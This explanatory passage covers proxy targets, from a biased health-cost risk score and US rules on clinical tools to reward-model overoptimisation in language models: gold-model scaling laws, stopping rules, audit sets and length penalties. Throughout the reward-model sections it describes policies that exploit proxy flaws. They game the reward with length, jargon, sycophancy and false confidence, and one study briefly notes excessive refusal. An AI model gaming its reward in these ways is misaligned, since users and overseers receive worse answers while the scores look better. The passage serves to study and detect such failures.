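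The choice of inputs can matter a good deal if cost is the only target available. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) returned to the health-cost case and trained a simple model and a complex one to predict future cost. At every programme size, the simple model found more of the high-needs patients. The bias checklist cites a study of stroke risk that suggests why. Its significant predictors included colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury, which have little to do with strokes but indicate that a patient uses a lot of health care. A model with many such inputs can learn who gets care as well as who is ill, and when the target is cost, learning both improves its predictions. So the playbook's advice seems right for a developer who can change the target, while a developer who can't should consider removing inputs.

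In *The long road to fairer algorithms*, a reply to the study, Kusner and Loftus (2020) wanted developers to go further and model the causes of the disparity. They argued that if a model of health needs has no data on access to care, its builders should work out how access might affect costs and how ethnicity might affect access. They also warned that several causal models can fit the same data, so choosing between them takes experiments or expert knowledge. The 84% reduction required no causal model, which suggests that a developer can find a better target without one. A causal model might be more useful for judging how far to trust the new target.

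### Illness records are a proxy too

A chronic condition enters the records only if the patient sees a clinician who diagnoses it. *Designing Equitable Algorithms* (2023) trained a diabetes risk model on doctors' diagnoses alone, then compared its predictions with a fuller measure that also counted patients whose blood tests showed the disease. The model underestimated risk in every group, and the error was especially large for Black, Asian and Hispanic patients, even though it had data on race and ethnicity.

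The same problem could affect the count of conditions in the hospital study. Black patients averaged 4.3 outpatient visits a year and white patients 4.9, so doctors may have missed more of the Black patients' illnesses. If so, the true gap in health was larger than the measured one. But Black patients made more emergency visits, which also produce diagnoses, so the size of the error is hard to guess. Blood test results depend less on diagnosis, but they are available only for patients who get tested.

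Even perfect record-keeping would not remove the problem entirely. *Target specification bias, counterfactual prediction, and algorithmic fairness in healthcare* (2023) argues that even ideally collected labels stand in for a target that decision makers define differently and nobody can observe directly. Using the score could also widen the gap between the labels and that target. If staff learn that recorded diagnoses get their patients into a programme, they have a reason to record more of them.

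### US rules on clinical decision tools

Federal rules require hospitals to look for discrimination in these tools, but which tools they must identify depends mainly on the inputs, not the target. *Nondiscrimination in Health Programs or Activities* (eCFR, 2024) forbids health programmes that receive federal money from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools", a term that covers anything they use to support clinical decisions, automated or not. Since May 2025, they have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each. The cost score used age and sex, so a hospital would probably have had to identify it, but for reasons unrelated to its flaw. This duty might not cover a similar score that used only diagnoses and past spending, although the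 general ban would still apply.

A federal court struck down the gender-identity provisions of the health care nondiscrimination rule in October 2025. HHS, the US health department, announced in June 2026 that it would keep enforcing the protections on race, age, disability and the remaining aspects of sex discrimination. But it has stopped using disparate impact to determine discrimination under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act (KFF, *HHS's Elimination of Disparate Impact to Determine Discrimination*, 2026). A practice has a disparate impact if it puts one group at a disadvantage without singling that group out, which is what the cost score did. The rule takes its grounds and enforcement methods partly from Title VI, so the change will probably make a score like this harder to challenge.

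Hospitals will also lose a source of information about their predictive tools. Since January 2025, developers of certified health record software have had to give users 31 facts about each predictive tool they supply, including its intended use, training data, validation and known limits. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026), a deregulatory rule from the federal office for health information technology, revises these decision-support requirements. According to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026), a commentary on the rule, the 31 disclosures and the developers' duty to manage their tools' risks both end on 28 December 2026. The office argued that clinicians rarely opened the information during care, that compliance discouraged investment, and that safety is a matter for the Food and Drug Administration and the nondiscrimination rule.

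Nonalgorithmic replies that the information was mainly for the hospital committees that buy and monitor such tools, and that many of the tools fall outside the Food and Drug Administration's review. It advises hospitals to demand the same information in their contracts and to record how often staff overrule a tool. Such records exist for a Medicare pilot in which AI helps decide whether to approve treatment in advance. In Texas, the AI approved 62% of requests, and the approval rate rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the requests.

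## Language reward models: optimising on purpose and scoring with a second judge

A hospital can compare candidate targets on past patients because next year's patients will resemble them. But optimising a language model can produce answers unlike any on record, so a proxy that ranked the old answers well may misjudge the new ones. Researchers therefore deliberately optimise a model against the proxy, often harder than they would for a product, and have a second judge score the results to find the point at which further optimisation stops improving the answers.

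### Turning comparisons into a score

A reward model is a trained model that predicts human judgements of an answer. To train one, developers show people a prompt with two answers and record which answer they choose. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, give the standard recipe. The model assigns each answer a score r, and the difference between two scores gives a prediction:

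P(answer 1 preferred) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

If the answers score 2 and 1, the model predicts a 73% chance that people prefer the first. Training reduces the average of log(1 + e^(r_rejected − r_chosen)) over all pairs. This loss is 0.31 for a pair that the model ranks correctly by one point and 1.31 for a pair it ranks wrongly by one point.

Developers then optimise against the scores through best-of-n selection or reinforcement learning, which makes high-scoring answers more likely. In reinforcement learning, they usually subtract a penalty proportional to the KL divergence from the starting policy. As *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the penalty keeps the policy's answers similar to those the reward model was trained on.

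### The gold-model experiment

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI set out to measure how far they could optimise against a reward model before the answers got worse. Human labels were too expensive, because the effects were small and fitting a curve takes many measurements. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, they replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. The experiment had four steps:

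1. A policy produced pairs of answers, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs by marking whichever answer it scored higher.
2. The team trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of these pairs and kept the rest for checking.
3. They optimised policies against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, mostly without a KL penalty.
4. They scored the optimised answers with the gold model.

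The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. Overoptimisation means optimising a proxy past the point where the intended goal stops improving. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the answer with the highest proxy score out of 10 was "A sponge", which scored 0.23 on a proxy with 12 million parameters and 0.48 on the gold model. Out of 100 answers, the highest proxy score went to a sentence about a tornado, which scored 0.90 on the same proxy and −0.34 on the gold model. Scores for a single question vary erratically, but averages over many questions follow a smooth curve.

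### Where the curves peak

Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting one. The team found one formula in d that fitted the gold score for best-of-n and another that fitted it for reinforcement learning. They estimated each formula's two constants, α and β, separately. The predicted gold score peaks where the formula's slope is zero.

| | Best-of-n | Reinforcement learning |
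| --- | --- | --- |
| Gold score | d(α − βd) | d(α − β log d) |
| Slope | α − 2βd | α − β − β log d |
| Position of the peak | d = α/(2β) | d = e^(α/β − 1) |
| Gold score at the peak | α²/(4β) | βe^(α/β − 1) |
| Whole gain lost | d = α/β | d = e^(α/β) |

(A caption in the study gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score for best-of-n, but that is the position of the maximum.)

With best-of-n, the gain disappears at twice the d of the peak, or four times the KL divergence. With reinforcement learning, it disappears at e times the d of the peak, or about 7.4 times the KL divergence. The reinforcement learning formula probably fails very close to the starting policy, where its slope is infinite.

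For best-of-n, the KL divergence follows from n alone. Rank all the answers the policy might give by proxy score, and let u be an answer's position from 0 (worst) to 1 (best). A single draw is equally likely to land anywhere, while the best of n lands at u with density nu^(n−1). KL divergence is the average logarithm of the ratio between these densities, log n + (n − 1) log u, taken over winning answers. The average of log u for the best of n is −1/n, which gives:

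KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 100, this is 4.61 − 0.99, or about 3.6 nats (the unit when using natural logarithms), so d is about 1.9. For n = 1,000 it is 5.9 nats, and reaching 10 nats takes about 60,000 answers. In a post about measuring Goodhart's law, OpenAI reports that its reinforcement learning runs on tasks such as summarisation typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall.

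Testers can use a single batch of N answers to calculate the average gold score of best-of-n for every n up to N. They first rank the answers by proxy score from worst to best. The answer at rank k has the highest proxy score in C(k−1, n−1) of the C(N, n) possible groups of n, so testers weight its gold score by that share and then add up the weighted scores.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. The formula predicted the new results well, which is much better evidence than a good fit to data they already had. They interpret α as partly reflecting the regressional mechanism, since noise makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score. They attribute β mainly to the extremal mechanism, in which the answers move away from the proxy's training data.

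The reinforcement learning curve also fits methods that train a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's preferences as the gold score and found that this curve had half the error of a quadratic one.

### What moves the peak

Larger proxies allowed more optimisation and produced higher gold scores. In reinforcement learning, α stayed nearly constant as the proxy grew, while β fell. The peak's position depends exponentially on α/β, so a rise in that ratio from 2 to 2.5 would move the peak from 7.4 nats to 20.

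More comparisons also helped, but only above about 2,000. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Training on the same comparisons four times did not change the gold score, but training on four times as many different comparisons raised it substantially.

The team tried only two policy sizes, and size mattered less than they expected. The 6-billion-parameter policy started out better than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

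At a given KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score was the same with or without the KL penalty, so the penalty worked like early stopping. The team warns that this result may depend on their training settings. KL divergence is also a poor way to compare methods, because reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to reach the same gold score.

Developers can also collect fresh labels and retrain the reward model partway through. If α and β stay constant and each of k rounds covers an equal share of d, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an extra gain of βd log k, so each doubling of the rounds adds about 0.69βd. This prediction at least roughly matches experiments by Wolf and colleagues, who found that retraining slows overoptimisation but helps less with each round, according to *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*.

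Gao and colleagues could not find a simple formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score a proxy could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This growth is very slow, since going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by only 40%. The formula fitted best in eight of their ten settings, although log M was often nearly as good. It still fitted well when random noise changed a third of the labels.

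They also proved an upper limit on the gain in a simplified model where the gold scores of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ√(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, and p is the share of possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. If K is much smaller than the logarithm, the policy leaves some of the information in the data unused. If K is much larger, the comparisons contain no more information to guide the extra optimisation, which risks exploiting the proxy's errors. Doubling the data therefore justifies about 0.69 nats of extra divergence. Since nobody knows p for a real system, the rule is more useful for adjusting a budget that already works than for setting the first one. The experiments used best-of-n and a reweighting of 8,192 sampled answers per prompt, and Aouad and colleagues have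 not tested the rule on actual policy training yet.

### Stopping without a second judge

A developer with no gold score needs another sign that the peak is near. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, derived one from geometry. They studied small simulated problems with finitely many states and actions, such as grids and decision trees. In 19.3% of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as optimisation of the proxy continued.

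In the space of discounted visit frequencies that Skalse and colleagues also used, the possible policies fill a region with flat walls, and each reward function corresponds to a direction. Optimising the proxy moves the policy in the proxy's direction, which also raises the true reward if the angle between the two rewards is below 90°. When the policy reaches a wall, it slides along the wall in whichever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

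Suppose the true reward points north and the proxy points 40° east of north. Someone who walks in the proxy's direction also moves north. If they meet a wall running 80° east of north, they can slide along it and still move slightly north. If the wall runs 110° east of north, following it takes them south while they still make progress in the proxy's direction.

The walker can detect the danger without knowing where north is. Along a wall at an angle φ to the proxy, the proxy rises at cos φ times its full rate. If the true reward is within an angle θ of the proxy, it can fall only when φ + θ exceeds 90°, or equivalently when cos φ < sin θ. The walker should therefore stop as soon as the proxy's gain per unit of movement drops below sin θ times its full rate. With θ = 40°, the threshold is 64%. The walker continues along the wall at 80° (φ = 40°), where the proxy rises at 77% of its full rate,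 and stops at the wall at 110° (φ = 70°), where the rate is 34%.

To use the rule, a developer must know an upper bound on the angle θ, which is the most wrong the proxy could be. If the bound is too low, the rule guarantees nothing, and if it is too high, optimisation stops too soon. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating the angle from the amount of training data or from a sample of expensive expert judgements, so the developer still needs some outside evidence about the goal.

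Even with the correct angle, the rule prevented every fall in the experiments only by giving up between 10% and 44% of the reward on average, depending on the environment. It loses this reward because it stops whenever any reward within the angle could fall. If the walker met a wall running 30° west of north, the proxy would again rise at only 34% of its full rate, and the rule would stop them while they were moving almost straight towards the goal. The rule also requires visit frequencies, which are hard to estimate in large environments. For language models, tracking a second judge's score is more practical.

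### Whether accuracy predicts the outcome

Running an optimisation for every candidate reward model takes a lot of compute, so developers usually compare them on an audit set, a fixed collection of examples for checking a proxy. RewardBench 2, a prominent audit set, has 1,865 prompts. Most come with one good answer and three bad ones, so guessing scores 25% on those.

Malik and colleagues tested whether the benchmark's scores predict performance after optimisation. For best-of-n, they used each of 113 reward models to choose among 16 answers per question, on tasks that included mathematics, coding and factual recall. The correlation between benchmark score and performance on these tasks was 0.87.

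When they then used 17 reward models to train policies by reinforcement learning, the benchmark was much less informative. It identified the weakest reward models, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of about the same quality. Some of the highest scorers produced worse policies because they came from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues conclude that a good score is "a prerequisite" for strong reinforcement learning but not sufficient. They advise developers to copy the training recipe of a top reward model instead of using the model itself. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) had also found only a weak positive correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the performance of the resulting policy.

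Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, offer one explanation. A reward model's accuracy depends only on how it orders answers, while reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. If all the policy's likely answers score between 0.50 and 0.51, training gets almost no signal, even if the order is perfect. They proved that the time needed to raise the true reward by a given amount is at least proportional to the variance of the scores to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to a thousandth makes this minimum time ten times longer. Best-of-n uses only the order, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice for it.

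To test this, they used an existing reward model as the ground truth and trained proxies on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a standard data set. They also compressed the ground truth's scores without changing their order, which produced a perfectly accurate reward model with little variance.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the data set's answers | Variance of scores |
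| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on the policy's answers | 66.0% | 63.0% | 0.63 |
| Trained on an even mixture | 64.0% | 75.8% | 0.56 |
| Trained on the data set's answers | 58.7% | 76.2% | 0.31 |
| Ground truth | 100% | 100% | 0.26 |
| Ground truth, compressed | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |

The compressed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on a proxy even worked better than training on the ground truth. After one pass, the gain in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and at −0.51 with accuracy on the data set's answers. An average of variance and accuracy predicted the gain best, with a correlation of 0.94.

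These correlations come from a handful of reward models, one of which the team built to have low variance, so the negative correlation should not be a concern when choosing among ordinary reward models. Accuracy still matters over longer runs, where the true reward levels off sooner, and may fall, if the proxy is inaccurate. In a further experiment with public reward models, training on the one with the highest variance raised the proxy score most, but that model was too inaccurate to raise the true reward much. The best reward model also changed from one policy to another, because the variance depends on which answers a policy tends to give, so no single ranking of reward models holds for every policy.

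More recent reward models often write out their reasoning before choosing between two answers. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, compared such judges with ones that only name a winner, using pairs of stories from Reddit. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. But when the team used both kinds to train policies, the judges that only named a winner produced the better policy in seven of eight settings, as scored by a 32-billion-parameter gold model. In a separate run, a reasoning judge that was 79.2% accurate also produced a better policy than a later version of the same judge that was 82.3% accurate. The two kinds of judge learned by different methods, so reasoning may not explain the difference between them.

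Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *EnGRICH* another weakness of accuracy for these judges. A judge choosing between only two answers can easily reach the right verdict for bad reasons, and training that rewards only the verdict reinforces those reasons too. Checking the judges' written critiques against points that human critics raised improved the judges on all seven benchmarks tested.

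### Auditing on the optimised outputs

If a fixed audit set goes out of date, testers can audit the proxy on optimised outputs, meaning those the system produces after training against the proxy. *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits* (Cieślak and Łubiński, 2026) shows how this can mislead when an answer must meet several conditions and a separate checker handles each one. Suppose a mathematics answer must be correct and in a required format, and a tester wants to evaluate the format checker. A common measure is the chance that the checker scores a random successful answer above a random failed one, with ties counting as half.

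Let q be the share of failed answers that have the right format and fail only on the mathematics. A perfect format checker rates these failures the same as successes and all other failures lower, so its score is 1 − q/2. Before training, q was 0.16 and a perfect checker would have scored 0.92. After training, the policy nearly always got the format right, q rose to 0.96, and the same checker would have scored 0.52, barely above chance. If a developer responded by retraining the checker on the new answers, the training data would contain hardly any bad formatting, and the checker could lose the ability to recognise it. Cieślak and Łubiński recommend testing each checker on the failures it is supposed to catch and keeping such failures in its training data. Adding optimised outputs to an audit set is therefore useful, but replacing the set with them could remove the failures that some checkers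 are meant to catch.

An average gold score can also hide problems. With a KL penalty of strength λ, the best policy multiplies each outcome's starting probability by e^(r/λ), where r is its proxy score, and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a robot succeeds 30% of the time, fails harmlessly 60% of the time and breaks something 10% of the time. If the proxy wrongly counts breakages as successes, scoring both 1 and harmless failures 0, then with λ = 0.5 successes rise to 62% and breakages to 21%. A tester who watched only the success rate would see it double and might miss that breakages had doubled too. *CriticHack* (2026), a study of robots and visual reward models, treats this pattern and the usual fall in the gold score as two parts of one continuum. It also found a reward model whose overall accuracy hid poor performance on the cases that optimisation made more common.

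### When the second judge is also a model

The gold judge in the gold-model experiment is itself a reward model, so the experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold labels but not any gap between those labels and what people want. Gao and colleagues name this as the experiment's main limitation. They also warn that reward models may share errors, so results from a synthetic set-up may not carry over to human judges. In the riddle example, the best of 30,000 answers described a pothole as a "structural vulnerability" that lets water in. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than "A sponge".

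*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* gives the usual defence of the set-up, that a small proxy imitating a large gold model resembles a large reward model imitating people. This resemblance makes it plausible that the general shape of the curve carries over to human judges, but it gives little indication of where the peak lies for them.

Raychev and colleagues tested how far their result depended on the gold model. Its choices matched the Reddit votes on 79% of held-out story pairs, but nobody had checked it on stories written by optimised policies. It also belonged to the same model family as the judges and, like the judges that won the comparison, named its choice without reasoning. A different and much larger model then compared the best policies from two of the settings. In 42 of 80 comparisons (52.5%, with a 95% interval of 42% to 63%),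 it preferred the policies trained by judges that named a winner without reasoning, so the check neither confirmed nor refuted the original result. In one of the settings, 94% of the stories from the policy that the gold model had rated higher began with the same line.

Shared errors make the gold-model test too lenient, because a flaw that both models reward will not lower the gold score. A falling gold score is therefore more informative than a rising one. The gold model can also misjudge unfamiliar answers, so a fall does not prove that the answers have become worse, but it gives a developer good reason to stop and investigate.

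Tasks with known answers avoid the problem. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on legal questions and compared its proxy reward with its accuracy. The proxy reward rose, while accuracy on 320 held-out questions fell by 43 percentage points. On those questions, 141 answers went from right to wrong and only four from wrong to right. The answers also became longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. The decline in accuracy was visible after 45 of the 476 training steps, when the recorded KL divergence was below 0.01. Training software often averages KL divergence over tokens, so this figure may not be comparable with the 10 nats that OpenAI reports. Still, the early decline is a reason not to rely on a KL budget alone.

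Most uses of reward models have no answer key, so people have to judge the answers. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) reports that nearly all earlier studies of overoptimisation used synthetic judges because human evaluation is slow and expensive. It suggests having people compare answers from different points in training, since absolute scores are hard to give, and converting the win rates into ratings. This requires many comparisons. Estimating a win rate to within 5 percentage points takes nearly 400, so following a policy through ten checkpoints would take about 4,000.

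## A length penalty: correcting one flaw and measuring the others

When a second judge shows that optimised answers are getting worse, a developer usually looks for the fault in the reward model and corrects it. Most corrections target a single feature, such as a preference for long answers. But the corrected reward model is a new proxy, and the next policy trained on it may exploit a different fault.

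### Pairs that differ in one feature

Comparing ordinary long answers with short ones reveals little about how much a reward model values length itself, because long answers also differ in content, layout and tone. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) isolated individual features by having a language model rewrite an answer to add a feature, then rewrite the result to remove it. They compared the two rewrites with each other, not with the original, so that any side effects of rewriting would appear in both. They tested length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness, with 100 questions for each. Four reward models scored the pairs, and three people judged each pair by majority vote.

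The reward models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time, while people preferred it 33.7% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Across all five features, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs, and for jargon and vagueness they disagreed on more than half. The models chose lists 89.5% of the time, but people chose them about as often, so a strong preference for a feature is not necessarily a flaw. Without the human judgements, a tester would have picked lists as the worst problem of the five.

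Some of the flaws probably came from the training data. In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, when only one answer used jargon, annotators chose that answer 54.4% of the time. The imbalance is small, and the jargon may just have accompanied better content, but a reward model can still learn to favour jargon as a rule.

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had the feature, added it to the rejected answer, and trained the models further on the results. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, almost entirely because of improvements on jargon and vagueness. Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% on lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% on sycophancy. Both increases are within the margin of error, but they make sense, because the original models had not favoured those two features more than people did. Scores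 on RewardBench, a general audit set, barely changed. The team did not train a policy against the corrected models, so their results don't show what effect that optimisation would have had.

### Twelve training runs

Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, did train policies against a corrected reward. They started with a Llama model of 3 billion parameters and a Skywork reward model of 8 billion, and subtracted a penalty for length:

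reward = reward model's score − strength × (tokens / 100)

Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. At a penalty strength of 8, cutting 25 tokens from an answer is worth 2 points. The team trained four policies for 600 steps each at each of three strengths (0, 4 and 8). Policies at the same strength differed only in their random seeds. The team then tested the policies on multiple-choice questions and on 1,000 open trivia questions, where the model had to give an answer and the probability that the answer was right.

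| Measure | Before training | Strength 0 | Strength 4 | Strength 8 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Multiple-choice accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |
| Accuracy on open questions | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one | 71% | 72% | 71% | 65% |
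| Right answers abandoned when the user objects | 65% | 58% | 65% | 60% |

The penalty shortened the answers, as intended, and multiple-choice accuracy held steady. A developer who checked only those two results would have approved it. But accuracy on open questions fell by 15 percentage points, and stated confidence became a poorer guide to whether an answer was right. Training without the penalty left all of these measures roughly unchanged, so the penalty caused both declines. Sycophancy, shown in the last row, had no clear trend.

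Lamparth and colleagues describe this as optimisation pressure moving from length to confidence. Their results are better evidence of a loss of accuracy than of that shift. The gap between average confidence and accuracy grew from 24 points to 43, but 15 of the additional 19 points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. The team also did not test whether the reward model's scores depended more on confidence among the trained policies' answers, or whether the penalised policies declined to answer more often. If confidence was incidental, the penalty simply overcorrected, removing something useful along with the length.

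Twelve runs of one small model are enough to show that a routine penalty can do this kind of harm while the usual checks look fine, but they are a poor basis for estimating how often it happens or how bad it would be in a larger model. The size of the effect in this experiment is also uncertain. The 95% interval for accuracy at strength 8 runs from 29% to 52%, and the fall in accuracy at strength 4 could be due to chance. The experiment also used only one set of training prompts, one reward model and one judge to mark the trivia answers.

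Miao and colleagues provide a little further evidence. They applied the same kind of penalty to three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with a different reward model, and answer quality still declined late in training. The remaining fault was excessive refusal, but they illustrated it with examples and did not measure it against an unpenalised policy, so the penalty may not have caused it.

### How a correction can move the problem

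Language models tend to hedge and elaborate when they are unsure, so long answers are often less confident. Reward models tend to score confident wording as a sign of quality. Shortening an answer by dropping its hedges therefore avoids the length penalty and may also raise the reward model's score.

Developers often estimate a correction from an audit set. Suppose they fit the proxy's scores there with a weighted sum of features:

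proxy = g₁ × length + g₂ × confidence + … + remainder

They then subtract g₁ × length. If they repeat the fit on the same audit set, the weight on length is now exactly zero and the other weights have not changed. The correction passes this check by construction. (The penalty in the training runs had the same form, but the team set its strength by hand.)

The policy's response to the corrected proxy, however, depends on its own answers. If long answers from the starting policy are usually hedged, the old reward for length was holding confidence down. Removing that reward lets confidence rise, even though nobody changed the weight on confidence. How far it rises depends on how the features correlate in the starting policy's answers, which may be quite different from how they correlate in the audit set.

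### What an audit set cannot distinguish

Lamparth and colleagues turned this into an impossibility theorem. Let r be the original proxy, r′ the corrected one, R the true reward and Φ the list of features. Consider any score B that a tester can calculate from the values of r, r′, R and Φ on the audit set, such as ranking accuracy, a win rate, a correlation or a distance measure like EPIC. They proved that there are four starting policies for which every such B is identical, although the same correction affects each policy differently. It succeeds with the first, succeeds with a side effect on another flaw with the second, shifts the bias and lowers the true reward with the third, and overcorrects with the fourth. A tester therefore cannot tell from these scores which outcome will occur, even if they know the true reward of every answer in the audit set.

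Suppose answers have three features (length, confidence and quality), each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The true reward is quality alone. The original proxy is length + confidence + quality, and the corrected proxy is confidence + quality. In the audit set, the three features are uncorrelated.

Now suppose the features are normally distributed in the starting policy's answers, and that confidence and quality are uncorrelated there. Let a be the correlation between length and confidence, and b the correlation between length and quality. Optimising a weighted sum of features moves the average of each feature by the sum of its covariances with the features, each multiplied by its weight, divided by β, the strength of the KL penalty. Optimising the original proxy therefore takes average confidence to (1 + a)/β and average quality to (1 + b)/β. With the corrected proxy, both end at 1/β.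 The correction has changed confidence by −a/β and quality by −b/β. With β = 1:

| a (length and confidence) | b (length and quality) | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Success |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Success with a side effect |
| −0.5 | 0.1 | +0.5 | −0.1 | Shifted bias |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

Neither a nor b appears anywhere in the audit set, so all four cases look the same there. (The published proof has a = +0.5 in the middle two cases, which makes confidence fall. Its definition of a shifted bias counts any change in an untargeted flaw, even an improvement, which seems too broad. The proof works equally well with −0.5.)

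The theorem shows that such cases exist, but they may be rare. Audit scores can still be informative on average, as RewardBench 2 scores were for best-of-n. The proof also assumes that the audit answers don't come from the starting policy. If they do, a tester who knows β can estimate what each optimised policy would produce by reweighting the answers by e^(score/β), as optimisation under a KL penalty does. The estimate is poor when the optimised policy favours answers the starting policy rarely gives, which is when a tester would most want an accurate one.

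### The measurements that suffice

A second theorem establishes what to measure instead. Let π be the policy optimised against the original proxy and π′ the one optimised against the corrected proxy. The tester needs the change in average true reward from π to π′, and the change in the average of every other feature that people regard as a flaw. Together these identify which of the four outcomes occurred, almost directly from how the outcomes are defined. The measurements are hard to make in practice. Someone has to judge the true quality of new answers, which is expensive and is why researchers use gold models. Someone also has to list the flaws, and a flaw missing from the list can get worse unnoticed.

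Lamparth and colleagues recommend that developers run best-of-n or a short stretch of reinforcement learning with both the original and the corrected reward model, on at least two starting policies of different origin. They also recommend reporting at least length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness, as well as the spread of the reward model's scores before and after correction. The spread matters because a correction that halved every score would leave all rankings intact, but the policy would behave as if the KL penalty had doubled.

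If quality falls, the developer can repeat the test with weaker versions of the correction. If one of them improves quality, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the feature probably carried real information about quality. The length penalty allows only a crude version of this test because it was tried at just one intermediate strength. At that strength, accuracy on open questions was no better than without a penalty.

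### Thirty published corrections

The team also retested an existing correction, a calibration method by Huang and colleagues that fits a smooth curve of score against length and subtracts it from the score. Five reward models each chose the best of 64 answers to every prompt. Across all answers pooled together, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.32 to 0.04. However, best-of-n only compares answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the average strength rose slightly, from 0.10 to 0.12. For three of the five reward models, the within-prompt correlation changed sign, so they now favoured shorter answers.

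The effects on quality were mixed and mostly small. In five comparisons adjusted for length, the corrected reward models chose worse answers than the uncorrected ones twice, better answers twice and about equally good answers once. All the win rates were within two percentage points of 50%. On school mathematics problems, one reward model's choices fell from 71.5% correct to 67.9% after the correction.

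Lamparth and colleagues then surveyed 30 published works on correcting reward models or the related methods that train directly on preferences. None reported the evidence needed to establish a clean success:

- In five, quality fell in at least one setting. For two of these, the evidence comes from the team's own retests.
- Twelve reported better quality after optimisation but did not measure enough of the other flaws to rule out a shift.
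- Thirteen did not isolate or measure the correction's effect on the quality of the optimised policy.

Balancing the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in the training data was one of the clearer failures. When Bu and colleagues tested this method, the policy's answers shrank from 198 tokens before reinforcement learning to 125 after it. A judge preferred them to the uncorrected policy's answers 25% of the time and rejected them 45% of the time.

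Most of the 30 works surveyed predate the standard, and some of the twelve report large improvements, so the survey should not be read as 30 failures. A developer might reasonably accept a correction that greatly improves quality but makes a minor flaw slightly worse. Still, none of the 30 measured confidence after optimisation, even though a length correction could obviously disturb it.

### Flaws that come out cleanly

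Some flaws seem to be removable by simple means. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) examined five reward models and corrected them by changing their internal activations. To remove a length bias, they took pairs of correct answers to the same question, one concise and one verbose, and recorded the reward model's activations for each. The difference between the average activations of the two groups, scaled to length 1, gives a direction p that roughly represents verbosity. For any new answer with activations h, they replaced h with h − (p·h)p, which removes the component along p before the model calculates a score. This method needs few labelled examples and no retraining.

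To test it, they measured how often reward models ranked a correct answer above an incorrect one, using both concise and verbose correct answers. An old reward model did much better when the correct answer was verbose. Several newer ones did worse, apparently because their developers had gone too far in curating the training data to discourage length. Removing the direction narrowed the gap in both kinds of model without reducing accuracy on concise answers.

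The same method worked for hedging. Adding "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers had reduced the reward models' accuracy by an average of 22.6%. After the correction, the models still scored direct answers higher on questions they had ranked correctly, and scored hedged answers higher on questions they had got wrong. The method also reduced a bias towards answers in particular positions. Fein and colleagues report no significant loss of accuracy on RewardBench 2. But the method didn't correct sycophancy or a tendency to favour the writing style of particular language models. Fein and colleagues suggest that these flaws are too entangled with other features for a single direction to capture.

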